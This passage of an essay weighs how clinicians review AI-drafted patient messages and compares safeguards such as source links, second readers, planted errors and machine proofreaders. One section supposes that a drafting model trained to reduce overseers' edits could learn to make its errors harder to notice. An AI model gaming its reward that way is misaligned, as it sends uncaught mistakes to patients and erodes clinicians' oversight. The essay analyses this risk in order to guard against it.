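Their study mostly measures the first. It draws on 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians, but no clinician edited the AI's drafts. A model estimated the edits by comparing each draft with a clinician's reply, so the study estimates how much editing a draft should get, which could be much more than a busy overseer would do. In one example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseated.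 The AI's draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician's reply asked whether she could be pregnant. Seegmiller and colleagues' method counts that difference as an expected edit. In practice, a hurried overseer might leave the diet advice alone, and the edit log would show that the draft needed no changes.

Their results also suggest how overseers could edit a tool's drafts less even as the drafts leave out more of what the overseers would have said. On one set of messages, the expert would have kept 7% of the text in untrained models' drafts, and those drafts contained 26% of what the expert said. After the training that raised the models' overall score, the expert would have kept 15% of the text, but the drafts contained only 16% of the expert's reply. The same pattern appeared on a second set. The trained models probably wrote shorter drafts, with less to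 delete and more to add. Real overseers might edit these drafts less because omissions are harder to notice than unwanted sentences.

Dartmouth's article also reports that adapting models to individual physicians' communication styles can reduce editing by 26%. That figure too seems to be an estimate, since the article leaves measuring physicians' actual editing time to future work. In the paper, the successful adaptations used themes common to good replies, such as empathy and follow-up plans, not the styles of individual physicians.

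### Training a system to go unquestioned

A poor measure does more damage once models are trained to optimize it. Guo and colleagues recommend that AI scribes learn from each clinician's past edits, in a controlled way. Misra and colleagues give a theory of how a model can do so, in which the goal is to keep the user's total amount of editing low, assuming that more edits mean a worse draft.

To see where this could go wrong, split the average cost of a draft into two parts:

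average cost = s + p × r × e.

Here s is the average amount of restyling per draft, p is the share of drafts with a serious error, r is the chance that the overseer notices and fixes such an error, and e is the length of the correction. This formula is a simplification and does not come from the paper. A system can reduce the overseer's editing by matching the overseer's style (lower s), making fewer errors (lower p), or writing in a way that makes errors harder to notice (lower r). Halving p reduces the editing by the same amount as halving r.

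In the invented example, the error rate p is 5% and the overseers' chance of noticing an error, r, is 30%, so 1,000 drafts contain 50 errors, of which 35 go out. If the system halved its errors, 17 or 18 would go out. If it instead halved the overseers' chance of noticing them, 42 or 43 would. Recipients would notice the difference, but overseers would make seven or eight corrections in both cases, so training would reward both changes equally. This could happen without any intention to deceive if the system's style happened to attract fewer corrections.

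How a missed error affects the model depends on which of the three training methods described earlier the developer uses.

- **Imitation.** If the overseer overlooked an error, the final text still contains it, and the model learns it as the correct answer.
- **Preference learning.** If the overseer changed nothing, the draft and the final text are identical, and the model learns nothing from comparing them.
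- **Reducing the cost.** An error that the overseer overlooked costs nothing, so the model has no reason to avoid it.

Preference learning is the safest of these for errors that nobody notices, though it doesn't correct them either. Imitation has a further problem if a tool also samples the overseers' voices from their sent mail. After the 1,000 drafts, that mail contains 35 or 42 seriously wrong messages that the overseers approved, and the next version of the tool would use these as examples of what the overseers say.

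The mathematics in the paper makes the dependence on careful users explicit. Let γ be the smallest chance that a user turns a draft into the ideal one, whatever the draft. Misra and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

gap after editing ≤ (1 − γ) × gap before editing,

where the gap measures how far the texts are, on the whole, from what an ideal system would write. If γ is 0.3, editing closes at least 30% of the gap. The proof assumes that γ is above zero. For an overseer who approves drafts unread, it is zero, and the formula no longer promises any improvement.

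Their experiments with simulated users show a milder version of this. A thorough user edited each draft to satisfy all of their preferences, while a less thorough one acted on only some of them each time. Before training, the model's summaries needed edits equal to about 95% of their length. Training the model to imitate the thorough user's edits reduced this to 54%, but imitating the less thorough user's reduced it only to 93%. Methods that combined imitation with preference learning reduced it to 44% or less, even with the less thorough user. All of the preferences were about presentation, such as bullet points or emojis, so the experiments don't show what happens when users leave factual errors in place.

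The loop may be weak in practice. With a generic voice, only 15 of the 615 edits in the example concern errors, so a system has far more to gain from fixing its greetings than from hiding its mistakes. Such training also usually penalises a model for moving far from its original behaviour, and developers can train for accuracy separately. But as the voice improves, error corrections make up a larger share of the edits. Once the overseers reword only 100 drafts, the share rises from 2% to 13%, or 15 of 115 edits. A system that already sounds like its overseer can gain little except by making fewer errors or by having fewer of them noticed.

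## Measures that could keep the review sharp

Many measures could guard against the mistake in the 59-word message, from changing the font to asking a colleague to read it. Researchers have tested only a few of them on AI drafts, and apparently none in an experiment that also varied whether the draft sounded like the reviewer. The last column of the table shows which view best supports each measure: that a familiar voice lowers scrutiny ("voice harms"), that it leaves review intact or improves it ("voice helps"), or that reliance on automation matters more than voice ("automation").

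| Measure | Tested on AI drafts? | Main cost | Best reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a plain draft, then add the personal style | No | Restyling can change the meaning | Voice harms |
| Mark what the AI wrote | Yes, mostly for its effect on editing | Little use if the AI wrote everything | Voice harms |
| Link claims to their sources | Yes, people stopped more errors | Up to a minute per claim | Voice helps, automation |
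| Second reviewer | In one small experiment | Another person's time | Automation, voice harms |
| Delay | No | Slower replies | Voice harms |
| Different typeface | No | Almost none | Voice harms |
| Write key points before seeing the draft | No | Some typing for every message | Automation |
| Prompts that force a judgment | Yes, with unclear results | Time and annoyance | Automation |
| Planted errors with feedback | Only to measure review, not to improve it | Extra drafts to read, false alarms | Automation |
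| Machine proofreader | Mostly on text by people | False alarms | Automation |

### Approving the content before adding the voice

If familiar wording makes people lenient, the obvious remedy is to add it only after they have approved the content. The physician would review a short, plain message, and the software would then put it into the physician's style. Zhang and colleagues proposed a button that rephrases a suggestion in the user's voice, which could be used for this second step. The physician still wouldn't have to reword anything, so people who value voice matching for the time it saves would lose little.

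But the patient then receives a text the physician never approved, and models often change more than people ask them to. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models sometimes changed the argument. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America wasn't ready for such cars. Claude Haiku changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and removed the "perhaps" from the second.

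The models also received an expert's comments on each essay. Some were about content, so the models may have been acting on them. But the models changed the essays' emotional tone even more without the comments. It is harder to say how often the meaning changed, because the researchers mainly measured the distance between numerical representations of the texts, and style can also affect that distance.

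Smaller changes may matter more in medicine. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase 800 sentences from radiology reports. Half of the sentences contained a hedge such as "suggests". Depending on the model, 24% to 38% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original, and four of the five models raised it more often than they lowered it. One model changed chronic lung disease from a possible explanation for a finding to the definite one. When the models rewrote the whole findings section of a report, only 2% to 5% of sentences changed in certainty.

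If a restyled message changed at the same rate, a five-sentence message would have a 10% to 23% chance of at least one shift, though many shifts would be harmless. Another model judged the certainty, and people who judged some of the same kinds of pairs agreed only weakly with one another, so some shifts must be very slight. Telling the models to preserve certainty, meaning and facts helped only a little. On scientific sentences, it reduced the share of changed paraphrases from 51% to 40%.

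Neither experiment tested restyling into a particular person's voice, but their results are still a good reason not to let a model rewrite an approved message without the physician seeing the result. The safest version adds only a greeting and a closing from the physician's template, which ordinary software can do without changing the rest. If the physician wants the whole message restyled, the software should show what changed, and it can reject any version that alters a number, a drug name, a "not" or a "perhaps". This rule would have caught the student's missing "perhaps" but not the reversed comparison.

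### Marking the AI's words and linking its claims

Marking which words came from the AI should make it harder for reviewers to mistake them for their own. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which 28 developers were bad at recognizing machine-generated code. When told that the code was machine-generated, they searched and verified more, and repaired it better. HaLLMark, an editor described in *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024), colors AI-written text orange and AI-influenced text green. Writers made more editing passes over the AI's sections than over their own.

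More editing doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors, though, and the pop-up warnings in the experiment with 669 writers didn't reliably change even the editing. Marks on AI text can also disappear when they would be most useful. In Zhang and colleagues' software, suggestions were gray until the writer accepted them and then looked like the rest of the text. Someone rereading a report a week later would have to remember which parts the AI had suggested.

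Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, built an editor that makes the AI's influence visible in another way. Writers paste in the AI text they consulted, and bars beside the draft show how closely the draft matches that text in wording, structure, meaning and sentiment. The four students in the follow-up test said the bars made them more aware of their use of AI, but one concluded that they could rely on AI more. Another tried to lower the bars, which could be counterproductive if it leads people to paraphrase, since Zindulka and colleagues found that people often claim an AI's idea as their own after putting it into their own words.

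None of this helps much with the physician's message, because the AI wrote all of it and coloring every word adds nothing the physician didn't know. Marking which claims have support would be more useful. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that shows the density of verified claims in a text. Participants who used it rated true texts 4.15 points higher than fabricated ones, while those without any signal showed no detectable ability to tell them apart. The study had 81 participants and an idealized interface. Real software would sometimes mark a false claim as verified, and people who trusted the marks would then miss the error.

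Links to the source let overseers check AI output for themselves. *Traceable Text* (2024) presents a design that connects each phrase in an AI summary of a medical note to the passage it came from. In the physician's message, the words "no results yet" could link to the patient's results. This would probably work better than an explanation from the AI, because a link makes checking easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

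*Beyond the Chat* (2023) provides the best test of such help on AI drafts. Thirty-five people customized sales emails for a fictional travel agency using suggestions from GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to include subtle factual errors about half the time. Without help, participants kept 23.4% of the inaccurate suggestions out of their emails. When the software warned them that a suggestion contained new, unverified information and offered web searches to check it, they kept out 43.5%. Participants then audited finished emails in a view that highlighted all the AI's text. For emails written with the warnings, the two stages together stopped or detected 73% of the errors.

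These are some of the largest gains anyone has measured on AI drafts, but they probably overstate what a clinic could expect. Participants seem to have worked without the warnings first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The auditors had instructions to verify every AI passage, and they only had to mark errors, not correct them. Each check took 44 seconds on average, about half the 90 seconds per message that a physician has with 40 messages and an hour to spare. The software also attached warnings to what the AI had added, so it didn't help auditors find what the AI had left out.

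### A second reader, a pause or a new typeface

A colleague who reviews the message has no reason to feel that it is theirs, whatever its style. That makes a second reviewer attractive if a familiar voice is the problem, and even if it isn't, two people should catch more than one. How much more depends on whether they miss the same errors. If each misses a share *m* of the faulty drafts, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

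m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

If two reviewers each miss two-thirds of the faulty drafts, as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation did, and their misses are unrelated, 44% of the faulty drafts will get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 56% will.

Research on visual search gives conflicting evidence about whether a second reviewer catches what the first one misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports, in a review of earlier work, that when one searcher misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too. But *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a laboratory version of mammogram reading in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets than individuals. The email audit is the closest evidence for AI drafts. By the figures above, the auditors caught roughly half of the remaining errors, though they also had highlighting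 and search links. A colleague who doesn't know the patient would find errors harder to catch, particularly omissions.

A delay is easier to arrange but less promising. The delay that removed the proofreading deficit in Daneman and Stainton's experiment lasted two weeks, which is too long to make a patient with a sore elbow wait. Shorter pauses may not help, since Chen and Howe also report that forcing people to search for longer doesn't reduce misses when the search is difficult. A long delay might even make the review worse, because people forget within a week which ideas came from an AI.

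In the collaborative-writing experiment, a substantial change of typeface seemed to make it harder for people to notice errors that a program had inserted into their own text. A new typeface could also hide errors in a voice-matched AI draft, if such a draft resembles one's own text with someone else's errors in it. The experiment therefore suggests keeping the same typeface when reviewing AI drafts, contrary to the common advice that writers change it before proofreading so that their text looks new to them.

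Making a text hard to read doesn't seem to help either. One experiment suggested that people solve trick arithmetic problems better in a faint, awkward font because it slows them down. In 2015 Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and their colleagues pooled its results with those of 16 attempts to repeat it and found no benefit. Changing the font also leaves the wording just as familiar. Someone who likes proofreading in a different font has little reason to stop, but a hospital shouldn't count it as a safeguard.

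### Deciding something before reading the draft

An overseer can list what a message must contain before reading the AI's draft, then check the draft against the list. A physician might type "knee better, elbow hurts, check labs, call if swelling". This should help most with omissions, because the physician can see which listed items the draft lacks. It should also weaken anchoring, so it makes sense even if the draft's voice has no effect on the review.

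No one appears to have tested whether it helps overseers to list their own views before reading an AI draft. The nearest evidence is discouraging: reading the scan before seeing the AI's advice did little to protect radiologists when that advice was wrong. But a written list may be harder to abandon than an impression, and it stays on the screen.

A tool could also offer key points instead of a finished draft. In Welzel and Vincent's main study, 47 people wrote about a short story. Those who saw a complete AI answer wrote text that was closer to it in wording, structure and sentiment than people who hadn't seen it. When the AI suggested a list of points instead, only sentiment was reliably closer. But each format was used for a different task, so the task may explain the difference. The physician would also have to write the message, losing most of the time the tool was supposed to save.

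Cognitive forcing functions are interventions that make people stop and think. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, and Buçinca and colleagues tested it on AI advice in 2021. Their methods included having people commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog*, such methods reduced automation bias in simple one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did, though people disliked the ones that worked best.

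Later results are weaker. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on predictions of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The methods worked especially poorly for people who don't enjoy thinking hard, who presumably need them most.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five tasks, such as tidying up council meeting minutes, and planted an error in three of them. One group was prompted to identify assumptions behind the AI's plan, one to consider what would happen if a step changed, and one to do both, while a fourth had no prompt. The group that looked for assumptions judged the drafts most accurately, but its advantage was reliable only over the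 group that considered changes to a step, not over the group without a prompt.

Worse, when Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of an accurate judgment were less than half as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt. The two analyses gave opposite results, so the experiment is a poor reason to add such a prompt. It also isn't a very good test of asking for a judgment first, because the questions came after the AI's response. That approach remains plausible for drafts, but the evidence for it comes from other tasks.

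### Planting errors on purpose

Airport screeners have the same problem as the physician, since nearly every bag is harmless. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes the airports' solution, software that inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of real luggage and tells screeners whether they spotted them. The screeners see more targets this way and leave a record of their performance.

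Reviewers need help because people often miss rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most a tenth of images. Reported miss rates go as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

The formula for the best threshold suggests that planted errors could help a reviewer catch more real ones. With one faulty draft in a hundred, the hypothetical reviewer with a d′ of 2 should miss 90% of the faulty drafts. If planted errors make one draft in ten faulty, the best threshold falls, and the same reviewer should miss only 54%. Among 1,000 real drafts with 10 errors, the reviewer would catch four or five instead of one. But false alarms would rise from fewer than one to about 18, and the reviewer would have to read about 100 extra drafts.

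Planting known targets may help people find real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. Adding planted Ts with feedback improved detection of the real ones, and false alarms stayed around 2% or lower. In a second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had been planted. A clinic that planted only wrong doses might therefore teach its physicians to find wrong doses but not other errors.

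Chen and Howe's results are less encouraging. They compared pairs of observers with single observers who saw many extra images, all containing a target, so that the total workload was the same. In their more realistic experiment, the added targets increased both detections and false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that observers had become better at telling images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. The comparison was demanding, though, since matching two observers with one is not a bad result. They also report that a short burst of frequent targets loses its effect within a few dozen images, so planted errors should be spread out.

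All of this research used images. Researchers have planted errors in AI text to measure how well people review it, but nobody seems to have tested whether a continuing programme of planted errors makes people better reviewers. Even if it didn't, a clinic would learn how often its reviewers miss errors, which it can't learn from edit logs. The software must be able to stop a draft with a planted error from reaching the patient if a reviewer approves it, and the planted errors need to include omissions as well as false statements.

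### Machine proofreaders and their false alarms

A language model can also check the draft. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on reports from Chinese hospitals. On 100 reports with 64 planted errors, DeepSeek-R1 found 61% of the errors. When given six example reports, it found 84%. Two senior radiologists found 84% and 94% of the same errors, two mid-level radiologists about 70%, and two trainees just over half.

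The researchers then had the model check 800 real reports. It flagged errors in 207, and 117 of these alerts (56.5%) were correct. Of the 90 false alarms, 17 still pointed to something that might improve the report. This is a good result, but it doesn't show how many errors the model missed.

Other proofreaders have raised far more false alarms. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 1,000 reports from an American database. With a single prompt, only 6.3% of its alerts were correct. When the model first extracted the relevant text and later rechecked its own alerts, this rose to 15.9%, and the number of reports people had to review fell from 192 to 88. The longer process still found about 14 errors and cost less than $6 in computing, but people had to review about six flagged reports for every real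 error.

Most of the gap between the two studies could come from how common errors were. If a share *p* of reports contain an error, and the model flags a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the sound ones, the share of correct alerts is

p × s / [p × s + (1 − p) × f].

Suppose a proofreading model flags 84% of faulty reports and 10% of sound ones. If 15% of reports are faulty, roughly as in Shen and colleagues' sample, 60% of its alerts will be correct. If 1% are faulty, as in Kim and colleagues' sample, only 8% will be. As a hospital's drafting tool improves, a larger share of the alerts will therefore be false, and clinicians who see mostly false alarms will learn to dismiss them.

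Machines also have trouble catching omissions. Nearly half of the real errors that DeepSeek-R1 found were omissions, but many radiology omissions are easy to check because the findings and the conclusion appear in the same report. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports a test of leading models and two commercial tools on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which would also accumulate when a clinic combines several proofreaders.

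A proofreader would need the patient's chart to find the mistake, because nothing in the physician's 59-word message is inconsistent. Ordinary software could catch this particular mistake without a language model, by checking whether any result has arrived since the AI wrote the draft.

If a model checks the draft, it should come from a different family than the model that wrote it, since models can favor their own text. The physician should also see the checking model's alerts only after finishing their own review. Otherwise they might search less carefully when there is no alert, as the mammogram readers seem to have done.

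### A procedure for clinic messages

No clinic has time to run every check on every message. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error, and a 45-second check raises the chance of catching one by 20 percentage points, about the gain from warnings and searches in the email experiment. Checking 100 drafts would then take 75 minutes and catch one more serious error. That time is well spent if the error could keep a child with diabetic ketoacidosis at home with advice about stomach viruses, but not if the error is about parking.

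A physician with an hour to review 40 messages might divide the time like this. The numbers are invented, and nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

| Stakes | Examples | Checks by the physician | Messages | Time each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Appointment times, forms | Read the draft | 20 | 30 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Medium | Stable symptoms, routine results | Write key points, read the draft, open the source of each medical claim | 16 | 105 seconds | 28 minutes |
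| High | New or worsening symptoms, changes of dose | Write the advice before seeing the draft, check every claim, ask a colleague to read it | 4 | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |

The procedure would have six steps:

1. Software sorts the messages by what the patient wrote. It shouldn't use the draft, because a draft that mistakes an emergency for a stomach bug would also make the message look routine. Anything that isn't clearly administrative counts as at least medium, and the physician can move a message up.
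2. The software lists any results, prescriptions or notes that have entered the chart since the AI wrote the draft.
3. For medium and high stakes, the physician types the key points or the advice. Only then does the draft appear.
4. The draft is in a plain voice and in a separate panel from the reply box, with links from its medical claims to the chart.
5. After the physician approves a medium- or high-stakes message, a second model compares it with the chart and the physician's key points. At the rates assumed above, 20 such messages would produce about three alerts, two of them false. At 40 seconds each, they would use up the last two minutes of the hour.
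6. The software adds the physician's usual greeting and closing from a template and sends the message.

The message about the elbow would count as medium. The abnormal result would appear in the second step, before the physician read the draft. If the physician overlooked it there, the link in the fourth step and the comparison in the fifth would offer two more chances to catch it. An omitted warning about swelling would be harder to catch, because either the physician would have to think of it in the third step or the second model would have to detect that it was missing.

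The colleague's time and the planted errors both add to the hour. If the clinic planted an error in one draft in 50, a physician who reviews 200 drafts a week would see about 16 in a month. That is too few to judge one physician, because a measured miss rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 12 points. Pooling results from ten physicians would reduce it to about 4 points. The clinic could then turn off one step at a time, such as the key points, for a random half of the messages, and drop that step if physicians caught just as many planted errors without it.
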